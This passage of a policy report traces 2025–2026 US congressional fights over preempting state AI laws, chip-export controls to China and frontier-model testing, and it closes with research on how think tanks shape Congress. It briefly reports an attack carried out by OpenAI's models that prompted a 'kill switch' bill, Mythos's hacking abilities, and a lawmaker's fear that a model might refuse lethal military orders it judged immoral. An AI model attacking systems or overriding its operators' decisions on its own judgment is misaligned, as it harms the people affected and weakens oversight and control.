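Cruz published a legislative framework for AI in September and kept a federal moratorium on the agenda. He also introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies ask the government to suspend federal rules that impede their AI products. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had asked a House subcommittee for federal sandboxes in April, but Utah already had a sandbox, so Cruz could have found the idea elsewhere. The bill also revived relief from federal rules, a part of Thierer's 2024 plan that the House had dropped. However, it would waive existing rules for particular companies, whereas Thierer had wanted to block new rules for everyone.

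The bill closest to Thierer's language got much less attention. On September 16 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives 2025). According to its official title, the bill would establish a national framework and a "temporary moratorium preempting certain State laws" that restrict AI in interstate commerce. The letter that Americans for Prosperity organized four months later used similar wording, which seems to have come from the bill.

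In mid-November House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and President Trump backed the idea on Truth Social the next day. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described members as "again shopping" the language. Outside reconciliation, the proposal needed 60 Senate votes, including some from Democrats, and it did not become law.

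Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of their BEAD money. Alan Butler, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), responded that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

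The order is closer to the Abundance Institute's ideas than to R Street's. In the spring, Chilson and a colleague had told the White House that agencies could withhold some federal money from states with restrictive AI laws, and the order does roughly that. But Cruz had used broadband money as a threat before the whole Senate in June, which gave the White House a more obvious model. The order also drops the idea of a pause for learning, since its task force, unlike a moratorium, has no end date.

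White House pressure also stopped a state AI bill without a court or a statute. In Utah, whose light touch Chilson had held up as a model for Congress, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill on frontier AI in 2026. The administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate. Fiefia then unseated a state senator and will join that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

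### Two Republican plans in March 2026

Blackburn released a discussion draft of her own AI bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on March 18, 2026. Two days later the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* finds that the White House and Blackburn plans agree on much. Both aim to prevent a patchwork of state laws, and both would protect minors and people whose voice or likeness someone copies with AI. They differ on liability and on how much state law to override. The White House would leave disputes over training data to the courts, while Blackburn, whose home state of Tennessee has a large music industry, would rewrite the Copyright Act.

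Cato preferred the White House's plan, and the Institute for Family Studies liked Blackburn's. Both plans left states room to protect children. Thierer had accepted in 2024 that preemption would need carve-outs, though his were for different subjects. Ten months of objections from Blackburn, the governors and Heritage explain the new carve-outs better than anything he wrote.

The law firm Manatt did not expect Blackburn's bill to pass as written. In *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* it predicted that her provisions on liability, youth safety and testing would reappear in narrower bills.

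The Federal Trade Commission tried next, voting 2–0 on July 1 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one by then, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

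### The Great American AI Act

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026 was the first serious attempt to combine preemption with federal rules on frontier models. They had been on opposite sides of the moratorium a year earlier. Obernolte had wanted "months, not years" but settled for three years, and Trahan, who had called the ban a giveaway, backed a shorter and narrower one.

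The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but leave laws on their use alone, Roll Call reported. Lichfield had drawn a similar line between building cars and driving them. Trahan's office listed the laws the draft would preempt, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, so the gentler word was probably chosen with Democrats in mind.

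In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also provides for "independent verification organizations" to check the companies, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

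The draft matches only part of what Thierer proposed. It takes regulation of frontier models away from the states and relies on CAISI, as he had asked in 2025. But in his 2024 paper he criticized a Biden official for wanting "an army of auditors", and the draft would create a private one. Outside audits are closer to the Foundation for American Innovation's agenda.

Events did much to bring about the change, which Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Until then, he writes, the White House had dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone has proposed, but thinks its preemption is so sweeping that the whole bill would be harmful as written. Americans for Responsible Innovation was already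 running ads against preemption in Trahan's home state.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a smaller bill drawn from the draft. It applies only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that exempts nearly every startup. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI and their protections for minors. In their summary, the sponsors still describe the aim as avoiding a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

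Then Democrats won the House. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in place. She has not released the full text. The outline doesn't settle who would decide which laws are more protective, and a company could argue about that in court for years.

### Where it stood in December 2026

Congress has not preempted state AI laws, and Trump's executive order remains the main federal action against them. H.R. 9925 will expire when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that by September lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, but he did not expect quick results.

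The technology industry is still asking for one set of national AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

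The industry is also losing some fights in the states. In his May 2025 testimony, Thierer quoted Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut, a Democrat, worrying about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". A year later, CCIA asked Lamont to veto a broad AI bill and warned him about a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

### How much of this was Thierer's doing?

Thierer has a good claim to having originated the moratorium idea. He published it first, brought it to Congress twice before the bill appeared, and sent it to the right committee at the right time. Lichfield, who thought the House version was a mistake, credits him with the idea, as does a supporter, the Consumer Choice Center, in *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*.

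The House clause was also unusual because it put no federal rule in place of the state laws. Thierer's earlier proposal had the same feature, so it is reasonable to guess that the drafters copied it. But the choice of a budget bill could also explain the missing federal rule, because the Byrd rule makes it very hard to include a detailed regulatory code in such a bill.

The House text left out the agency reviews and the carve-out for insurance, which would have been strong evidence that it drew on Thierer's work. It kept the temporary halt to state laws, which the companies also wanted. The drafters may well have drawn on both the companies, which had lobbyists and campaign money, and Thierer, who had precedents and a respectable name for the policy.

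After July 2025, the bills moved toward what the moratorium's critics had asked for. Two Heritage writers had called the moratorium too long and too broad, and the next serious version was shorter and narrower. Blackburn and then Heritage wanted standards before preemption, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft combined them. But Heritage deserves little of the credit. Any bill that needed 60 votes in the Senate needed Democrats, and Trahan would have demanded most of those changes whatever Heritage had published.

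An early draft of the May 2025 text, or an account from the aide who wrote it, could settle where the moratorium came from. Congress exempted itself from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders have no right to request either one.

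## Chip-export controls and frontier-model testing as comparison cases

A free-market think tank, the technology industry and the White House all wanted the moratorium, so it is hard to tell whose idea Congress followed. Their influence is easier to distinguish in the fights over chip exports and frontier-model testing. National-conservative groups and China hawks wanted tighter chip controls, while Nvidia and the White House AI czar did not. On testing, the pressure came mostly from advocacy groups, AI companies and accidents, and right-of-center think tanks played a minor role.

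### A bill modeled on arms sales

Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025, the same month the administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which reviews large foreign arms sales, and his bill would apply the same procedure to chips. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China or another adversary. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution.

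That procedure is weaker than it sounds, because the president can veto the resolution. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) counts about 300 attempts to stop arms sales this way over 50 years, none of which succeeded. The real bargaining happens earlier, when the State Department shows proposed sales to committee leaders in confidence. The department generally holds a sale back if a leader objects. If the same custom developed for chip sales, Mast's committee would gain considerable leverage over Nvidia's business. A committee has reason to favor a framing that gives it more power, regardless of what the think tanks have written.

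The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) lists American Compass, FDD's lobbying arm and Americans for Responsible Innovation as outside supporters. In it, Oren Cass of American Compass calls the bill "how America First policy looks". The groups had presumably seen the bill's text before its release and could have commented on it, but their endorsements don't show that they changed it.

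Months earlier, the Senate had passed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, as part of the 2025 defense bill. The act would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Negotiators dropped it from the final text after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

### What Cass and Pottinger told the committee

Mast introduced the bill 26 days before the Foreign Affairs hearing on January 14, 2026, so the testimony cannot have inspired it. He also made most of the argument himself before either witness spoke. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), he compares chips to missiles and fighter-jet engines, cites Pete Hegseth's new AI strategy for the Pentagon, and says that because AI helps improve other AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". Mast used this premise to argue for staying in front, though Kevin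 Kiley had used it at House Judiciary in September to argue for safety research.

Cass opened with two sentences saying that advanced compute is essential to the AI era and that denying it to adversaries is a matter of national security. He then said he had copied them word for word from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and used the president's own policy to attack the president's decision on the H200. He blamed the reversal on business executives, above all Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and endorsed Mast's bill by name.

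In this case a think tank adopted the administration's wording, and a committee then took it from the think tank. The administration may have originally gotten the wording from think tanks, since the Foundation for American Innovation and R Street had both sent the White House suggestions for the Action Plan.

Cass also complained that the industry's arguments contradict one another. He said companies sometimes claim that American chips will become permanently entrenched in China, and sometimes that China is catching up so fast that American companies may as well profit while they can. The two claims can't both be true, though different people may be making them.

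Matt Pottinger of FDD organized his testimony around three "myths":

- **China's chip industry is only "nanoseconds" behind.** The word was Huang's. Pottinger answered with Chinese sources, including an Alibaba scientist who saw at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. He also cited a former US official's estimate that the best American chips, about five times as powerful as Huawei's, would be 17 times as powerful by 2027.
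- **Chip sales will make China "addicted" to American technology.** A Chinese chip-industry official had just told state media that the purpose of importing chips was to catch up.
- **America has already lost.** Pottinger replied that American companies still design the best chips and dominate cloud computing.

The Chinese scientists are fairly credible because they were admitting a weakness. But some of them also want Beijing to let them buy from Nvidia, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage.

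Pottinger asked Congress to reverse the H200 decision, stop China from renting American computing power, and press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their own controls on chipmaking equipment. Mast's bill did less, since it left H200 sales legal unless Congress objected. Like Cass, Pottinger avoided blaming Trump. He said the president "may not be aware" of how much damage the sales would do and encouraged members to contact him.

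### The campaign against the bill

A few days before the committee voted, about a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, attacked the bill on social media within two days of one another. Khawam reports that their posts shared phrases and that two had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". Several described Mast's bill as a Democratic effort. The publication Model Republic found that some of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that has run undisclosed paid campaigns, but it did not identify who paid. Mast blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection.

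David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, shared a post saying that the bill would handicap Trump and added one word, "Correct."

Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman, supported the bill. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that the group gave the committee's Republicans a fact sheet answering the critics. In it, the group cited China's admission that it cannot beat America without better chips, which had been Pottinger's main evidence a week earlier. The group also said the bill would support Trump's Action Plan, as Cass had. It may have borrowed from the witnesses or worked from the same public material, but in either case an advocacy group from outside the right gave Republican members conservative arguments just before they voted.

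The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21. Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted no and did not explain their votes at the meeting. Darrell Issa, who had chaired the September 2025 hearing on state AI laws, voted present. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Congress is not a good regulator", which was about the closest anyone came to making the free-market case that day.

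Since December, a deal with Democrats had added to the bill a two-year ban on sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China. Mast said the revision drew on "technical assistance" from the administration, so some officials were helping to write a bill that Sacks opposed.

Republicans were willing to restrain Trump's policy but not to criticize it in writing. They voted down a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endanger national security. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the bill "codifies" security requirements from the Commerce Department's own H200 rule. By Khawam's reading, the January text went further than the rule and would also have canceled every license already granted under it and frozen new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

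Mast told the public that the bill kept American chips from "Chinese commie spies", according to Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast’s AI OVERWATCH Act*.

### Into the defense bill

The committee's approval did not guarantee a vote in the full House, where Majority Leader Steve Scalise had taken no position. The bill advanced instead in the Senate, where Jim Banks of Indiana got his version into the annual defense bill in July, with the Blackwell ban cut to 18 months. Banks, too, presented it as Trump's idea, saying in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that he wanted to "reinforce President Trump's policy".

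Two more bills were due to go in with it, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that week. All three had sponsors from both parties in both chambers. By December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, they would do the following:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block other advanced sales, and restrict remote access to advanced chips in other countries |
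| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, after giving allies 150 days to align their own rules |

Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, from servicing restricted machines in China. The revised version would require them to get American permission first.

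*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills 2026) reported that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or weaken the provisions. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill, according to AEI's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on one text, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had died. On November 17, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, sought a similar outcome in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt 2026), which argued for a defense bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

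Nvidia's Huang then stepped down in November amid allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely. On November 19 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published details of the administration's chip approvals. The Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties by May 11, 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon has linked both companies to the Chinese military. An approval isn't a completed sale, and Nvidia says it made only limited shipments and has since stopped them.

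The administration blocked China's remote access to the newest chips that same week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said in an interview that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

Senate Republicans disagreed. Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, called the Megaspeed affair "just the tip of the iceberg". Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, a member of the Banking Committee, predicted that Elizabeth Warren and several Republicans on the committee would pursue Nvidia even if Trump pressed his party to drop the issue. *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, a briefing from the left-leaning Talking Points Memo, described a veto-proof majority as possible.

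Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Banking Committee chairman, first signaled support for the chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He gave the last approval the package needed shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang, who was running Nvidia again. Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act and was now claiming to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

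Scott's move is about as close as these cases come to a chairman changing position, but the timing doesn't suggest that the think tanks persuaded him. In June, David Feith of Hudson had given Scott's committee a list of six bills to pass. Scott endorsed the chip bills almost six months later, after the Nvidia scandal.

As of December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include all three bills but had not released the final text. If negotiators drop the bills, they will expire when this Congress ends in January.

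### How much the think tanks contributed

Think tanks can claim more credit on chip-export controls than on most AI bills. American Compass's fall 2025 paper asked for location checks on chips, limits on foreign chipmaking equipment and an end to remote access, and all three are in the package. The group supported Mast's bill from the first day, and its chief economist testified for the bill. It also signed the August letter asking House leaders to put chip bills into the defense bill, which they later agreed to do.

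But American Compass also wanted to end all sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the package would still allow H200 sales case by case. The Blackwell ban came from a bargain with Democrats, and the review procedure came from a 1976 arms-export law that Mast's committee already used every year. The Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026) also claims some of the credit, saying the committee has "consistently warned" about advanced chips. AI companies have given the same warning. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors would benefit from better hardware, has compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

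The think tanks probably helped most by providing political cover. A Republican who voted to limit Trump's discretion could cite Cass, FDD and the president's own Action Plan, and say, as Warren Davidson of Ohio did at the January vote, that the bill "implements the offensive plan President Trump has laid out".

### Beall's two races

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, tried to use the China argument for a different purpose. In June 2025 he told the Select Committee on China that America was in two AI races, one with Beijing for commercial and military advantage and another toward superintelligence. He described the second as a race between humanity and its own creation that nobody can win, only survive.

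He proposed to "protect, promote, and prepare". Protecting meant keeping Chinese military researchers from buying or stealing American technology. Promoting meant deregulation at home and selling American AI to allies. Preparing meant a narrow dialogue with Beijing about superintelligence and perhaps a treaty, if each side could verify the other's compliance.

Two of the three proposals in the testimony were ordinary Republican policy. The first could have come from Hudson and most of the second from the Abundance Institute. That made it easy for a Republican to like the testimony but leave out the unfamiliar part. The Select Committee's hearing when it returned to AI in April 2026 was about Chinese theft.

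Beall also didn't explain in his opening statement how the two races are related. The same companies and chips serve both, so a policy that speeds up the first race will tend to speed up the second.

*Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the administration was planning a September summit with Xi Jinping on AI risk. The planned summit resembles the dialogue Beall had wanted, though by then the Mythos announcement and the attack on Hugging Face had given the White House its own reasons to hold one.

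### Hawley's bill and the April roundtable

Josh Hawley went further on model testing than almost any think tank on the right. In the fall of 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment, whereas CAISI's tests are voluntary.

Heritage published its article in favor of mandatory tests above a capability threshold in February 2026, months after the bill, so Hawley didn't get the idea from it. Constituents are another possible source. The parents who testified at his chatbot hearing in September 2025 gave him reason to distrust AI companies. But chatbot harms are very different from catastrophic risk, and the bill's origin remains unclear.

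More Republicans discussed the subject on April 16, 2026, when Eric Burlison's House Oversight subcommittee held its roundtable on AI and American power. Burlison was as enthusiastic as he had been at the "moonshot" hearing a year earlier, and compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek*. But Eli Crane of Arizona asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

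*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), which reports this exchange, has "fears of 'destruction'" in its headline, which makes Republicans sound more alarmed than they were. Crane is the only Republican it quotes on that point. William Timmons of South Carolina asked about pornographic deepfakes. John McGuire of Virginia worried that a model might block American forces from taking lethal action it classed as immoral, which is nearly the opposite of a complaint about unsafe AI. The darkest predictions came from Democrats. Min feared "a revolution", and Maxwell Frost doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire".

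Members' most specific worry came from the AI company Anthropic, which had just announced that its Mythos model was so good at hacking that only selected customers could use it. Many members brought this up. Beall, a panelist, told them that Congress risked the country's competitive edge if it ignored national security problems in AI. Robert Atkinson of ITIF, a technology think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, told members that he didn't think AI was going to kill them. He then asked the government to "seriously fund AI safety research".

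### The bills of summer 2026

The least controversial testing bill was the first to advance. On June 25 the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law and authorize money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Two think-tank witnesses, Adam Thierer of R Street and Yusuf Mahmood of AFPI, had backed a stronger CAISI, though Thierer wanted it to replace state rules and Mahmood wanted it to catch Chinese sabotage. A voluntary testing center can do both without imposing requirements on companies.

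Two stronger bills followed on July 23. One was the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft Great American AI Act. A separate bill let the sponsors advance the safety rules without the rest of the draft, but they kept some preemption, the draft's most divisive issue.

The other was a "kill switch" bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, ties it directly to the attack by OpenAI's models. The incident supplied the framing, and there was little time to publish a policy paper before the bill appeared. An audit under the first bill might find a dangerous model before it does damage, but a kill switch helps only if officials learn of the danger in time and can still reach every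 copy.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them, probably the FRONTIER Act, combined transparency rules, incident reports and outside audits.

Knapp, who works for the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, thought preemption was the main obstacle. He wrote in August that Congress was focusing on the powers of the states and neglecting safety rules that had wider support. He acknowledges a stake in the question, but the histories of the two issues support his view, since no chip bill would require states to give anything up.

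### Republicans after September 2026

Amodei's September call for a slowdown, which nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies supported, might have helped the testing bills, but Trump's "hoax" posts two days later made it risky for Republicans to endorse it. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026), an opinion article in The American Conservative, reported that congressional Republicans were among those repeating the president's message. It said their main argument was beating China and their chosen villain was effective altruism. Heritage's June backgrounder had used both, but so had many podcasts, and Republicans in September were following Trump.

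Some prominent conservatives broke with him. Steve Bannon appeared with Bernie Sanders at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on September 15. But Bannon holds no office, and it is hard to find a Republican committee chair who took up Amodei's proposal. Hallas (2026) predicted in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump was heading for a fight with Congress, but few elected Republicans seem to have wanted one.

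The Senate showed some interest in narrower measures. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on a proposed antitrust exemption that might have removed one obstacle to Amodei's plan. On October 8, less than a month after Trump's posts, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a bill directing the secretary of defense to write reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The bill was milder than the mandatory security standards Mahmood had requested, but it had at least one Republican sponsor and treated frontier models as a matter of Pentagon procurement.

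### Why chips got further

| | Chip exports | Frontier-model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources of the framing | Republican chairs, China hawks, American Compass | Advocacy groups, AI companies, the summer's incidents |
| Right-of-center think tanks | Organized support, with free-market groups opposed | Scattered support, mostly for CAISI |
| White House | Sacks opposed the House bill; other officials helped draft it | Trump called the danger a hoax |
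| Best committee result | 42–2 in House Foreign Affairs | CAISI bill advanced by House Science |
| Early December 2026 | Leaders agree to add three bills to the defense bill | No testing law |

Both efforts faced some White House opposition, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. Trump had restricted chip sales in his first term and praised the idea in his Action Plan, so the chip bills' supporters, including Cass, Mast and Banks, could answer the opposition by claiming to be defending his policy against bad advice. Supporters of testing could cite CAISI's agreements with the companies, but after Trump's "hoax" posts they could quote much less from him in their favor.

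The chip bills were also easier to attach to the defense bill that Congress passes every year, which a president has to veto in full to stop a single provision. Chips belong in that bill as a military matter. Rules on how OpenAI tests its models fit less naturally, though the October bill on Pentagon contractors was a step toward making them fit.

The two policies also differ in who bears the costs. Most of the cost of chip controls falls on a few hardware companies, and Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China. The leading AI developers mostly gain when their Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but testing rules would bind the leading developers directly. These developers disagree about such rules, and the free-market groups oppose most testing rules on principle.

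Think tanks were better organized on chip-export controls, which went further than frontier-model testing, but that isn't good evidence that their organizing made the difference. Republicans had distrusted China for years before American Compass wrote about chips, and a group that argues for something members already believe will look influential. Testing was harder to argue for because it required Republicans to worry about American companies. Mahmood, the think-tank witness who came closest to making that case, did so by talking about China.

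## What political science shows about think tanks and Congress

When a member of Congress uses the same language as a think tank, it shows that they agree, but not that the think tank influenced the member. Suppose a committee chair already wants Congress to override state AI laws. He invites a witness from R Street to a hearing and later complains about a "patchwork" of state rules, just as the witness did. He would have had the same opinion, and probably held a similar hearing, if R Street had never written about AI.

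A think tank's influence on a committee chair is the difference between what he did and what he would have done without it. Nobody can observe what he would have done, so researchers have to estimate it. Most studies of think tanks instead count testimony and citations, which a think tank would get whether it changed the chair's mind or he already agreed with it.

A think tank can also influence a chair who already agrees with it. Political scientists call this help a legislative subsidy, meaning research, drafts and arguments that let an ally do more of what he already wanted. E. J. Fagan, who wrote *The Thinkers*, a book on party-aligned think tanks, gave an example in an interview with Grossmann (2024), *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*. In early 2010 Democrats wanted to finish their health reform but had just lost their 60th Senate vote. Scholars at the Center on Budget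 and Policy Priorities, a progressive think tank, wrote a memo explaining in 13 steps how to do it through budget reconciliation, and the White House adopted the plan. By Fagan's account, the memo changed what Democrats thought they could pass.

### Whom committees invite

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, is the largest study of witnesses. The researchers collected 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorted 755,540 witnesses into 18 types by employer. Federal officials made up 25 percent of the witnesses. People from think tanks and universities, which the researchers counted as one type, made up about 8 percent.

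House committees invite more of these researchers when a hearing has no bill attached. Once there is a bill, they turn more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which can tell them how the people affected will react. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You 2025), a summary of their later book, explains that members are more open to different views before they have a position to defend. If that is right, a think tank has its best chance of changing a committee's mind before it has written anything. By that standard, Adam Thierer's filing on the moratorium was better timed than his testimony.

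Divided government also helps researchers get invited to testify. When the president's party doesn't control the House, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities rises by two percentage points, about a fifth of its 9.3 percent average. The share of federal officials falls by 2.6 points, presumably because the majority doesn't want to give the other party's administration a platform. Government will be divided again in January 2027, so think tanks and universities might expect somewhat more invitations. Ban and colleagues did not measure witnesses' ideology, however, so their results don't show whether R Street would receive any of the additional invitations.

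They also tested what witnesses contribute by counting words associated with analysis in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Officials and researchers used the most of these words, and ordinary citizens used among the fewest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in testimony that averaged 1,923 words. That difference is small, and it measures only vocabulary, since a witness can use many analytical words to defend a wrong figure.

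In 1995, the new Republican House majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress on new technology. Ban and colleagues found that invitations to researchers then fell by at least 24 percent at the two committees that had relied on it most, House Energy and Commerce and House Science. They think the committees had lost the people who knew which experts to call. The same two committees now handle much of the House's work on AI.

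Fagan's results seem to show the opposite. In LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks*, he counted witnesses from six such think tanks, including Heritage, AEI and Cato, and found a surge in the mid-1990s, just as Congress was cutting its own analysts. The two findings can both be true because Fagan followed six think tanks across Congress, while Ban and colleagues compared two committees with the rest and grouped university scientists with think tanks. Congress may have been hearing from fewer scientists and more policy advocates.

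### Whom committees cite

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) uses a database of about two million policy documents from 1998 to 2021 to check whether a committee's citations of think tanks depend on which party controls the chamber.

House committee documents are more likely to cite a think tank when the party closer to its views controls the chamber. The odds that a document cites a left-leaning think tank are about 50 percent higher under Democratic control, and the odds that it cites a right-leaning one are about 20 percent lower. The second result is only just statistically significant. In the Senate, Democratic control raises citations of left-leaning think tanks but makes no clear difference to citations of right-leaning ones. The evidence that Republican control helps right-of-center think tanks therefore comes only from the House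 and is fairly weak.

A citation in a committee document may not come from the committee, either. Much of the material filed under a committee in the database is hearing transcripts and witnesses' written statements. If Thierer cites an R Street paper in his testimony, the database could record it as a committee citing R Street, so this measure, too, partly reflects who was invited to testify.

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, April 2025), examined 49,345 committee documents and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite a scientific paper as those from Republican-controlled ones. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite one as those from right-leaning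 think tanks.

The two sides also mostly cite different papers. Only 5 to 6 percent of the papers were cited by both, less than half of what chance would produce. A follow-up by Furnas and Wang (2026), *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, put the overlap at 6.7 percent, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*. In one example from the *Science* article, the left-of-center Urban Institute and the right-of-center Employment Policies Institute each wrote about the minimum wage. Together they cited 62 papers, with one in common. The Urban Institute had looked for research on who gains and who loses, while the Employment Policies Institute had looked for research on jobs. Each had chosen its framing before its evidence, and AI papers that start from concern for startups probably cite different evidence from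 those that start from concern for children.

Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, on how much they trust scientists.

| View of scientists | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust them at least partly to produce unbiased, accurate knowledge | 96% | 64% |
| Trust them completely to do so | 44% | 10% |
| Find the National Academies "very trustworthy" on policy | 61% | 23% |

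A letter from scientists about catastrophic AI risk would therefore probably carry less weight in a Republican office than in a Democratic one, though most Republicans in the survey had some trust in scientists. The survey is a rough guide to Congress, because its respondents included lobbyists, journalists, judges and executives as well as aides. Its questions were also about scientists and scientific organizations, so it doesn't show whether Republican aides trust Heritage or AEI more.

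### Do think tanks pull the parties apart?

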